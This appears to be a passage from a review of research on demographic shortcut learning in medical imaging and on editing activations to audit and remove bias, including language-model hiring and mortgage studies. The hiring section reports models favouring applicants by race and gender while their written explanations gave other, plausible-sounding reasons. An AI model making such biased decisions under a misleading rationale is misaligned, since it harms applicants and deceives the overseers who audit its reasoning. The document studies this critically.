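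One experiment used three versions of each person's scan: one without a mark, one with a mark next to the diseased region, and one with the mark in the opposite half of the brain. The same network was then trained on each version from the same five random starts, so any additional gap between the groups must come from the mark.

With the mark near the diseased region, the network detected 94% of ill people who had the mark and 74% of those who did not. It also misclassified 27% of healthy people with the mark as ill, compared with 8% of those without it. Its overall accuracy was 88%, up from 85% on the unmarked scans, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

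The team tried several remedies. Reweighing gives more weight to the rarer combinations of group and disease, so that the mark no longer predicts disease in the training data. Unlearning changes the representation until a second head can no longer predict the mark from it. The gaps below are in percentage points, after subtracting the small gap for the same people without marks.

| Training | Mark nearby: true positives | Mark nearby: false positives | Mark far away: true positives | Mark far away: false positives |
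|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.1 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| Reweighing | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Unlearning | 12.2 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

After reweighing, using the mark no longer helped the network predict, and the gap disappeared. Unlearning left more than half of the gap when the mark was nearby, although the team reports that the network could no longer predict the mark better than chance.

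That report can only be true of the head used in the unlearning. After unlearning, the network still classified about 73% of people with the mark as ill, compared with 33% of those without it. Someone who knew only its diagnoses could therefore guess who had the mark with about 70% accuracy. A new probe could do at least as well by copying the disease head. So an adversary's failure to detect an attribute during training is weak evidence that the attribute is gone.

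Maps of the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that most influenced the ordinary network highlighted both the diseased region and the region of the mark. After reweighing, the mark's region had about as much influence as in the unmarked scans.

In *Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?*, Stanley's group also used synthetic brain images to study where a network encodes the planted bias. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), that study examined the network layer by layer and found that the network encodes some signals that it does not use for the main task.

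### Race and sex in Alzheimer's diagnosis

An earlier study, *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025), looked for shortcuts in real brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). It first confirmed that networks could recognise sex and race from the scans. F1 scores were 0.87 to 0.93 for the two sexes, 0.98 for White people and 0.77 to 0.81 for Black people, although the test set included only 17 Black people.

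They then trained networks to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. In the baseline data, the mix of groups was about the same in training and testing. In the biased data, one group was overrepresented among the training scans from Alzheimer's patients and the other among those from healthy people, and the test set had the opposite skew. Two biased datasets were skewed by sex and one by race.

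Performance dropped markedly in the sex experiments, and more for Alzheimer's scans than for healthy ones. It generally rose for combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for rare ones, as expected if the network uses sex as evidence. Reversing the skew makes the drop larger than it would be among patients with no link between sex and disease.

The drop was smaller for race. ADNI includes so few Black patients that the team could not create an equally strong skew. They also acknowledge that one of their two types of network, trained from scratch, may have had too few Black patients with Alzheimer's to learn from.

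The team tested whether the biased networks relied on the same brain regions as networks trained on sex or race. They ranked the regions by their influence on each network, subtracted the baseline network's ranks from those of the biased network and from those of the sex or race network, and correlated the two sets of differences. With one type of network, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 for sex and 0.32 for race. With the other, they were 0.66 and 0.67 for sex and 0.08 for race.

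These numbers are less impressive than they look, because subtracting the same baseline from both rankings would produce a correlation of about 0.5 even if the three original rankings were unrelated and equally spread out. The team ran a permutation test to allow for this, and only three of the six results were significant. One of these was the race result with a correlation of 0.08, which is hard to interpret. The changes in performance are better evidence of a sex shortcut than the brain maps are, and the evidence for a race shortcut is weak.

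In the follow-up, Achara's group applied a far stronger skew to CheXpert. The training set had 4,975 images of women with a pleural effusion, 4,975 of men without one, and only 25 each of women without one and men with one. On a balanced test set, the two types of network correctly classified only about 26% and 35% of patients in the group on which they did worst. Networks trained on balanced data did much better.

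Achara and colleagues also trained probes to predict sex from both sets of networks. For ResNet50, the AUC was 0.92 after skewed training and 0.91 after balanced training, so the probe results barely revealed the shortcut. For InceptionV3, it was 0.88 after skewed training and 0.76 after balanced training. Whether a probe can detect a shortcut may therefore depend on the network's design. This could also explain why Jones and colleagues found stronger encoding after biased training, while ResNet50 showed almost no difference.

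### How realistic the planted biases are

These experiments show that biased data are enough to make networks turn group membership into unequal errors, but not how often this happens with ordinary hospital records. Most of the planted skews are much larger than those in the records. The age difference between NIH patients with and without effusion, for example, is three years, not 11, and the correlation in the shortcut test was correspondingly weak. The actual rate of false labels is unknown, and Jones and colleagues note that even their "clean" labels may contain some underdiagnosis.

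Real errors are also less random. In the calculation above, doctors missed a random quarter of group B's ill patients, so a network could still learn that clear signs of disease usually mean disease. If doctors instead always missed the mildest quarter, a network that recognised the group would learn to call all of those patients healthy, and the true positive rate for group B could fall by 25 percentage points. Randomly flipping labels may therefore understate the harm from the same number of systematic errors.

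Some designs come closer to real conditions. Stanley's mammogram study put the false labels in the less extreme of the dense categories, where mistakes are more plausible. Parikh and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions that several people had outlined, and assigned looser outlines to the images of darker skin. Real annotators drew every outline, but the researchers created the stronger association with skin colour. Brown's biased dataset contains only real patients with their original labels, and the team created the bias entirely by choosing which patients to leave out.

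Real data also contain several biases at once. Stanley and colleagues point out that reweighing worked perfectly on their single planted bias but has failed on some real datasets. The generated brains do not represent any real demographic group, and the groups in the mammogram study were machines, so neither experiment directly concerns race or sex.

Brown's finding for enlarged hearts in CheXpert bears most directly on race in unaltered records. Networks that encoded race more strongly had larger gaps in error rates between Black and White patients, and some networks were fairer than the one trained in the ordinary way without being less accurate. Glocker's probing study found no strong evidence that networks used race information in CheXpert, but it examined other diagnoses.

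Brown's result may also be partly due to age. Black patients in CheXpert are younger on average, so training a network to make race harder to predict may suppress information about age too. The network's fairness would then change with its encoding of race even if the disease head used age but not race.

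## Experiments that edit a network's activations

Changing the training produces a different network for every condition. To test whether a particular trained network uses an attribute, researchers can keep its weights fixed and edit its activations while it runs. They pause the computation at some layer, change the part of the representation that encodes the attribute, and run the remaining layers. If the decision changes, those layers respond to whatever the researchers changed. A probe cannot show this, because it replaces the prediction head instead of testing it.

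### Finding a direction and moving along it

Most of these experiments assume that an attribute corresponds to a direction in the representation. The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's:

d = mean of h in group A − mean of h in group B.

Here h is the list of activations for one person. Dividing d by its length gives a direction u of length one, and the product h · u measures how far along that direction a person lies. There are three common edits:

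- Steering adds a multiple of the difference: h′ = h + αd. A positive α moves a person towards group A and a negative one towards group B.
- Projection removes the component along the direction: h′ = h − (h · u)u. Everyone then has the value zero on it.
- Affine editing moves everyone to the midpoint between the groups: h′ = h − (h · u − b)u, where b is the average of the two groups' mean values of h · u.

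Suppose two equally qualified applicants have the activations (2, 1) and (0, 1). The first number encodes group and is 2 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B. The second encodes qualifications. Then d is (2, 0), u is (1, 0) and b is 1. A head multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and accepts anyone who scores above 1.4.

| Edit | Activations, A and B | Scores with weights (0.5, 1) | Scores with weights (0, 1) |
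|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) and (0, 1) | 2.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Steering B towards A, α = 1 | (2, 1) and (2, 1) | 2.0 and 2.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Projection | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Midpoint | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.0 and 1.0 |

The first head accepts the applicant from A and rejects the equally qualified one from B. All three edits make the two applicants' scores equal, so this head uses the attribute. The edits don't change the second head's scores, because it doesn't use the attribute.

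However, midpoint editing gets both applicants accepted, while projection gets both rejected. An edit can therefore show that a head treats two people differently without showing how a head that had never learned the attribute would have treated them.

Projection, which sets everyone's value to zero, can do more damage than setting everyone to the midpoint between the groups. If the groups had values of 102 and 100, zero would produce activations unlike any the later layers normally receive. The midpoint, 101, would stay within the usual range.

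### Concept activation vectors and LEACE

The doctor classifier in the review by Du and colleagues is an example of a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The investigator collects pictures that show a concept, such as women, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector v. The next step is to calculate how quickly the network's score for a class changes as the activations move along v. In the formula that *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives, with slightly different symbols, this sensitivity is

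S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v,

where h(x) is the representation of picture x and g is the rest of the network. The final result, called the TCAV score, is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive.

In the example above, S is 0.5 for the first head and 0 for the second. But the TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so a high score does not establish that the concept matters much to the decision. A head that gave the group a weight of 0.001 would have a positive S for every applicant and the same TCAV score as the first head, 100%.

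A second method aims to remove an attribute completely, at least for linear classifiers. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same mean activations. Equal means are enough because a linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean. If the means are equal, its average output is the same for all groups. For the usual (convex) loss functions, replacing each person's output with the group average can't increase the expected loss, so the classifier does no better than one that gives everybody the same output.

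Many edits would make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − m).

Here m is the overall mean. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The edit subtracts the result from the original activations, which removes a single direction when there are two groups. Belrose and colleagues erase an attribute from a deep network by applying the formula to each layer in turn, since later layers might otherwise reconstruct what an earlier edit removed.

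The guarantee covers linear classifiers on the data used to fit the edit. It also concerns averages. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal average scores do not imply equal rankings. If four people in one group score 1, 1, 1 and 5, and four in the other all score 2, both groups average 2, but a threshold of 1.5 accepts one person from the first group and everyone from the second.

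### Hiring decisions by language models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested midpoint editing on language models that screen job applicants. They gave the models 111 real résumés from information technology workers, repeating each one with only the name and pronouns changed to signal a Black or White man or woman. They used the models to decide whether to interview each applicant, and included one of four warnings against discrimination in every prompt. The most explicit warning prohibited favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them.

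When the prompt contained little other information, the models treated the groups almost equally, as earlier studies had found. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black applicants over White ones and women over men. When the prompt described Meta and asked for a yes-or-no answer, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had race gaps of 6 to 9 points.

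The cause of these gaps is unknown. The statement on Meta's careers page about wanting people from all backgrounds might have encouraged them, but they were about as large after the researchers deleted everything about diversity, and they also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed most of the race gap in the Meta prompts, but the gap returned when the prompt also demanded a highly selective choice. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found race or gender given as a reason. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the name and pronouns. In one case, the applicant had about 20 years of experience in government and military computing, and either of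 the model's explanations would look reasonable on its own. It accepted "Tamika Williams", whose skills it called transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

Editing activations requires access to a model's weights, so the researchers used four models whose weights are public. They calculated the race and gender directions from a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios. Before normalising each direction, they divided every coordinate by its standard deviation so that a few very large activations would not dominate. They then moved the activations at every layer and token to the midpoint between the groups.

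In a further test, they replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black institutions, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly White students. The table shows the interview rate for Black applicants, or those from the historically Black colleges, minus the rate for the others. Figures are in percentage points, averaged over the four warnings.

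| Model | Names, simple prompt | Names, Meta prompt | Names, Meta, edited | Colleges, Meta prompt | Colleges, Meta, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

Comparing résumés that differ only in the name already shows that the decisions depend on the name. The edit also shows that most of this dependence passes through the directions found in the artificial scenarios. The edit is more informative in the college test, because colleges differ in prestige and academic focus as well as in the race of their students, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models inferred race. But a race direction from an unrelated dataset should have little to do with academic focus, and editing it removed most of the gap.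 Karvonen and Marks consider this their strongest evidence that the models inferred race from the college, although they acknowledge that they can't show this inference is the only cause of the gap.

They report that editing always reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points. That is true of the averages, but averaging cancels out gaps in opposite directions. With the Meta prompt and names, the edited Mistral model favoured White applicants by 3.2 points under one warning and Black applicants by 1.8 points under another. The largest gaps for a single warning after editing were 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender, both in Gemma-3 12B. Some of this is probably noise, since a few points amount to only a handful of résumés.

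It is also unclear how widely the method works. Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan (2025), who erased race information from two smaller language models. The edit roughly halved the bias but transferred poorly from one prompt template to another.

### Side effects of the edit

Closing the gap also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point in Gemma-2 and Mistral but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma-3 models. In preliminary tests, simple projection to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect this happened because Gemma-3's activations are exceptionally large.

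The interview rates changed too. With the Meta prompt, Gemma-3 12B originally accepted 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants. After editing, it accepted 67% of both. Mistral's rates went from 34% for White applicants and 46% for Black applicants to 33% for both.

Karvonen and Marks interpret such changes mainly as the correction of bias. But if the edit only placed each applicant between the two groups, the new rates should fall between the old ones, and they didn't in either model. The midpoint came from artificial scenarios, so it may not lie between the activations for Black and White applicants when the model reads a résumé. The direction may also affect how favourably the model judges applicants in general. In either case, the edited model treats the groups almost equally but applies a different standard from the original, and an employer would have to check whether that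 standard is a good one.

### Equal mortgage decisions, different activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) began with a model that had no gap, unlike the models Karvonen and Marks edited to remove one. The two Bank of England researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of artificial mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. The main model was Gemma-3 12B, also used in the hiring study, and it could only approve or deny each application.

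The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs. The model approved the White applicant in 12 of these and the Black applicant in 10, so there was no sign of discrimination. Its confidence did not differ noticeably by race either.

The activations did differ. For each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann took the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its decision, and averaged the difference within pairs:

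μ = (1/N) Σ (h for the Black name − h for the White name), summed over the N pairs.

The length of μ was close to zero in the first layer, grew to about 1,200 in the second-to-last and dropped to about 8 in the last. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal and then suppresses it just before it answers. The growth in μ is weaker evidence of amplification than it appears, because activations in general can grow from layer to layer. Relative to the activations, μ was about 1% at both layer 24 and layer 46, so its growth between those layers may mostly reflect growth in the activations overall.

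To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they steered the model by adding αμ to the activations of one layer at a time, with α up to 40. They used 100 of the pairs, in which the model had approved 32 White applicants and 31 Black ones. At the highest strength, steering the approved White applicants towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all approvals into denials. The same edit in early or late layers had little effect. Steering denied Black applicants towards the White average rarely turned denials into approvals, and the remaining combinations also changed few decisions.

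Tripathy and Buckmann see this asymmetry as a bias in one direction that comparing outputs would not reveal. It may also have arisen because the denied applicants were further from the threshold. The model denied more than two thirds of all applications, including most of those with low credit scores, and an edit strong enough to reverse a borderline approval may be too weak to reverse the denial of an applicant with very poor credit. Comparing approved and denied applicants for whom the model was equally confident would help to distinguish the two explanations.

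The asymmetry was different in Qwen2.5-14B, which also made equal decisions on the original applications. Steering was most effective at reversing its decisions about Black applicants, and it worked in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where it had an effect, the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of less than half, which means the edit had made its output incoherent.

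The researchers also took the difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 of Gemma-3, where steering had not worked, and added them at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, an α of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They conclude that the later layers still carry a signal relevant to the decision and not just accumulated noise. This seems right, but the late vectors are much longer, so their greater effect at the same α may be partly due to their length.

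A further test suggests that the signal concerns race and not just a change of name. When both names in each pair came from the same racial group, the average difference was much smaller, and steering with it reversed far fewer decisions. Here, too, the shorter vector changed the activations less, so a comparison between vectors of equal length would be more convincing.

### Could influence, or does

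If μ is about 1% of the size of the activations, adding it 40 times changes them by about 40%, which is more than any change of name would do. The later layers may never have processed such activations during training, so their response may be poor evidence of how they handle real applications. Because Gemma-3 had to choose between two answers, it would have returned a decision even if the edit had badly disrupted it.

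A large edit can also exaggerate a real but tiny effect. Suppose the head in the earlier example had the weights (0.01, 1). The two applicants would score 1.02 and 1.00, both well below the threshold of 1.4, and the group would affect the decision only for people almost exactly at the threshold. Steering the second applicant towards group A with an α of 40 would add 80 to the first activation and 0.8 to the score. The applicant would then pass, and researchers could report that steering reversed the decision. The head does use the attribute, but so weakly that an audit of thousands of ordinary cases might show no gap.

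The mortgage experiment shows that the race signal can influence decisions when someone strengthens it, but it doesn't show that the signal has much influence on ordinary decisions. The equal outputs are better evidence about ordinary decisions, but only for prompts like the ones tested. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that a bias a model suppresses in one setting can resurface in another.

The hiring study has an example of this in the same model, Gemma-3 12B, which had almost no race gap with simple prompts and a 10-point gap with realistic ones. That gap favoured Black applicants, whereas steering the mortgage model towards the Black average caused denials. The tasks are different, so the results do not contradict each other, but predicting the hiring gap from the steering experiment would have given the wrong direction.

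Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders to try to identify what the race signal consists of. These networks express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and many such features correspond to a recognisable concept. At four layers, they looked for the features whose activity differed most between Black and White names after accounting for the financial details. None had an obvious connection with race. The information may be spread over many features, or the dictionary of about 16,000 features may be too small to include one for race. An auditor who searched only for a "race feature" would have found nothing, even though steering could reverse the model's decisions.

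### Steering within a model's usual range

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, propose a form of steering that partly answers the objection about size. A white-box audit is one in which the auditor can examine and change the model's internal calculations, while a black-box audit uses only inputs and outputs. Their method first moves each input to a neutral position and then adds a controlled amount of the concept:

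h′ = h − ρu + λv, with ρ = (h − h₀) · u.

Here h₀ is the average activation for neutral texts, u is the concept's direction, and v is the same direction rescaled to match how strongly the model associates a set of sample texts with the concept. A λ between −1 and 1 therefore roughly covers the model's range on ordinary text. The auditor runs each case with 11 values of λ, fits a straight line to the results, and uses the line's slope as the sensitivity score.

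They applied this to models with seven or eight billion parameters in four simulated tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. For admissions and medicine, both kinds of audit mostly found differences under one percentage point, so the new method does not find bias everywhere. In credit scoring, the model read descriptions of 1,000 loan applicants and estimated the probability that each was a bad credit risk. The table shows the estimate for women minus the estimate for men, in percentage points. For steering, it shows the sensitivity score instead.

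| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Most one-sided names | Names at least 90% one sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 | −0.4 |

Changing the stated gender made almost no difference for Llama-3.1, while steering indicated that the model rates men as considerably worse risks. To check whether ordinary inputs could produce such a gap, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names, using American birth records to find the share of girls among babies with each name. Names given almost exclusively to one sex produced a gap of 4.3 points, close to the steering score. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, the names also produced a gap in the same direction as steering, but the stated gender did not.

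This is much better evidence of actual influence than steering alone, because a lender's model would process applicants' names. But the agreement depends on using the names most strongly tied to one sex. When the team included every name whose bearers are at least 90% one sex, the gap for Llama-3.1 fell to 1.3 points, which is closer to the result for stated gender. The steering score seems to be near the worst case, and the effect on an average applicant would be smaller.

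To check whether steering also disturbed the models' use of other information, the team estimated how much of the variation in the predictions came from each financial variable, such as credit history or length of employment. For the most important variables, these shares changed by at most 0.01 under steering, compared with up to 0.07 when names were in the prompt. In this task, at least, the gender direction had little effect on how much the financial details influenced the models' predictions.

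### Directions that carry something else

In the trial task, the model read a single statement by a defendant, in either African American Language (a dialect common among Black Americans) or mainstream English, and had to convict or acquit. The race direction came from other texts in the two dialects. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, was the most sensitive, with a score of 19.7 points on the conviction rate when steered towards the Black end of the direction.

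A second race direction, derived from texts in which people wrote as members of different racial groups, gave a score of only 4.6 points for the same model. The two directions came from different layers and had different scales, which may explain some of the difference. When the prompt instead stated the defendant's race, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than White ones. The other three models also convicted less often when the prompt described the defendant as Black, and more often when steering moved their activations towards the Black end of the race direction.

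The models may have learned to avoid open discrimination but still discriminate when race is implicit. Alternatively, the dialect direction may capture something besides race, such as informal language or swearing, which might make a defendant sound guiltier. Cyberey and colleagues note that the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one in its label. This makes it hard to say what a score of 19.7 measures.

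This can happen with any direction derived from groups that differ in more than one way. Suppose applicants in group A have average activations of (2, 1.5) and those in group B (0, 1), because group A is also better qualified. The difference is now (2, 0.5), which mixes group and qualifications. Midpoint editing moves two typical applicants from (2, 1.5) and (0, 1) to (1, 1.25). A head with the weights (0, 1), which ignores the group, changes their scores from 1.5 and 1.0 to 1.25 each. An investigator would conclude that the head had used the group, when the scores changed only because the edit averaged the applicants' qualifications.

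Matched pairs avoid most of this problem, since only the name on the résumé changes and the qualifications stay the same. But a name may suggest social class or age as well as race. An edit that doesn't change the network's output is also ambiguous. Cyberey and colleagues point out that some concepts need more than one dimension, and a network that encodes an attribute in several redundant ways may still use it after researchers edit one of them.

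### Erasure in chest X-ray models

The same patient cannot belong to two age groups or races at once, so researchers cannot make matched pairs of real X-rays. In experiments on medical images, they therefore have to compute the directions from X-rays of different patients, who also differ in many other ways.

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase age, sex and race together in the experiment that narrowed the underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40. The gap for patients aged 40 to 60 also narrowed, from 8.6 points to 3.5 on BiomedCLIP and from 6.9 to 5.1 on RAD-DINO. Average diagnostic AUC fell by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. The gap for the youngest group narrowed in every repetition, but there were only three.

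The results for other groups were less clear. On BiomedCLIP, before erasure, the program underdiagnosed patients aged 80 and over 2.7 points less often than the reference group. After erasure, it underdiagnosed them 3.5 points more often. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 points to 4.4, but the confidence interval for the change included zero.

The narrower age gaps do not show that the original heads learned a prejudice from false labels, since the earlier prevalence calculation produced an age gap even with perfect labels. Removing age may not account for the whole change either, because the edit also removed two other attributes and anything that varied with any of the three.

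The erasure was also far from complete. A small nonlinear probe still recovered sex from the edited RAD-DINO representation with an AUC of 0.994. Even a linear probe reached 0.68, which Askari and Golnari suggest is because they fitted LEACE to single images but tested the probes on each patient's average.

In the hiring experiment, Karvonen and Marks left the rest of each language model unchanged, so any change in its decisions came from layers that had already learned their task. Askari and Golnari instead repeated their whole audit after erasing age information, which apparently included training new diagnostic heads. A new head can adapt to the loss of age information by relying more on other features. The smaller gaps therefore show how fair a head can be if it learns from the edited representation, which is useful for someone building a new program. Measuring how much the original heads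 used age would require keeping their weights fixed and giving them the edited representation.

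## What removing the attribute can guarantee

The erasure experiment on chest X-rays left sex almost fully recoverable, so it can't show what complete removal would achieve. Several theorems cover that case, giving the consequences for decisions and errors when no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can extract any information about the group from the representation.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, trace the attempt to build such representations to a 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues. They think the approach's one unique advantage is that it splits the work between a trusted regulator and a data user, such as a lender. The regulator, which has access to everyone's race or sex, computes the representations and passes them on. The lender can then train any model on them without the regulator having to inspect it.

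### Two kinds of invariance

In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two possible requirements for a representation. Z denotes the representation, A the group, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the decision.

- Marginal invariance: Z has the same distribution in every group, so P(Z | A = a) = P(Z).
- Class-conditional invariance: Z has the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome, so P(Z | Y = y, A = a) = P(Z | Y = y). Ill women and ill men then share one distribution, and healthy women and healthy men share another.

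Marginal invariance implies demographic parity. A prediction head that never receives A turns each value z into a decision, so a group's rate of positive decisions is the total probability of the values that the head accepts:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Z = z | A = a), summed over the accepted values of z.

Under marginal invariance, nothing on the right depends on the group, so the rate is the same for everyone.

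Class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds by the same argument, applied only to people with outcome y:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Σ P(Z = z | Y = y, A = a), summed over the accepted values of z.

The right side is again the same for every group. Setting y to 1 gives equal true positive rates, and setting it to 0 gives equal false positive rates. Neither proof depends on the head's weights, so a regulator could let the lender choose the head.

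Real methods achieve invariance only approximately, but if Z reveals little about the group, decisions based on Z can have only a small parity gap. Suppose a lender approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Someone who guessed "A" for every approved applicant and "B" for every rejected one would be right about 50% of A and 70% of B, or 60% on average. In general, guessing the group this way from a decision with a parity gap of d gives an average accuracy of (1 + d)/2. So if no classifier can identify the group from Z with an average accuracy above 55%, no decision based on Z can have a parity gap above 10 points.

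*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes bounds of this type and notes the difficulty for regulators, who must certify how completely the association with the group has been removed. They cannot do this with a probe, because a better classifier might recover more than the probe does.

### What parity costs in errors

When prevalence differs between groups, a classifier that satisfies demographic parity must make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. Parikh and colleagues also credit the bound to a 2019 paper by McNamara, Ong and Williamson.

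The proof is short. Write π for a group's prevalence, e for its error rate, and f for the share of people flagged as ill, which parity makes the same in both groups. If f differs from π, at least that share of the group must have the wrong result, so e ≥ |π − f|. Adding the two groups gives

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − f| + |f − π₂| ≥ |π₁ − π₂|.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, with 40 ill in A and 20 in B, and the network could diagnose everyone correctly. Parity still requires it to flag the same number in each group.

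| People flagged in each group | Ill people missed in A | Healthy people flagged in B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 |

The two groups' error rates always add up to 20 percentage points, the difference in prevalence. With 30 people flagged in each group, the network detects 75% of the ill people in A and all of those in B. It wrongly flags nobody in A and 12.5% of the healthy people in B. Both groups have an error rate of 10%, but the parity requirement alone makes the network violate equalized odds.

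The bound doesn't determine how the errors are split between the groups. Training usually minimises total error over all patients, which favours the larger group. If 90% of patients belonged to A, flagging 40% of each group would give an overall error rate of 2%, with every mistake in group B. Flagging 20% of each would raise that rate to 18%.

Zhao and Gordon also proved that if the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups, an invariant representation helps bring the groups' overall error rates closer together. But equal error rates can consist of missed illness in one group and false alarms in the other, as the row for 30 people shows.

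### Aligning people with the same outcome

Class-conditional invariance doesn't force any errors in this example. The network can flag all 40 ill people in A and all 20 in B, because it only has to treat the two groups alike among ill people and among healthy people.

It does conflict with calibration when diagnosis is imperfect. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with representation z is ill are

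odds = π / (1 − π) × P(z | ill) / P(z | healthy).

Class-conditional invariance makes the likelihood ratio for z the same in both groups, but the prior odds are 0.67 in A and 0.25 in B. A value of z that implies a 50% risk for someone in A therefore implies a 27% risk for someone in B. The head gives both people the same score, so the score is wrong for at least one of them.

A representation of this kind still encodes the group, as does the output of even a perfect classifier. In the example, guessing "A" for ill people and "B" for healthy ones has an AUC of 0.60, so an auditor who required an AUC of 0.5 would reject a perfect diagnostic classifier.

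Equalized odds is also a limited guarantee. A network can satisfy it by missing more disease in the group it used to serve better. It is measured against recorded outcomes, which may contain doctors' own errors. It can also hide differences in severity among ill patients, as Petersen's group explained in a 2023 paper.

Class-conditional invariance has an advantage when prevalence changes. Suppose the network that flags 30 people in each group is used at another hospital, where 60% of group A is ill. If it still detects 75% of them, it now flags 45 people in A and 30 in B, which breaks parity. Equal true and false positive rates would stay equal, because they don't depend on how many people are ill. This holds only if ill patients look the same at both hospitals and healthy patients do too, and the tests on outside hospitals showed that error rates often change by different amounts in different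 groups.

### Seven prediction tasks

Parikh and colleagues tested these results on five tables of personal data and on CheXpert X-rays labelled for edema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart. To widen the differences in prevalence between groups, they removed half the positive cases from the group that had fewer. In the Dutch census data, where the task is to predict who has a high-level occupation, this lowered the rate from 33% to about 20% for women and from 63% to about 62% for men.

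The experiment compared ordinary training (O in the table) with two versions of fair normalizing flows, a method that estimates each group's distribution in the representation and penalises differences between those distributions. Marginal alignment (M) aligned whole groups, and class-conditional alignment (C) aligned people from different groups who had the same outcome.

| Data and groups | Parity gap: O | M | C | Equalized-odds gap: O | M | C |
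|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, sex | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Adult (income), sex | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Crime, racial make-up of communities | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit, sex | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Edema, sex | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
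| Enlarged heart, sex | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

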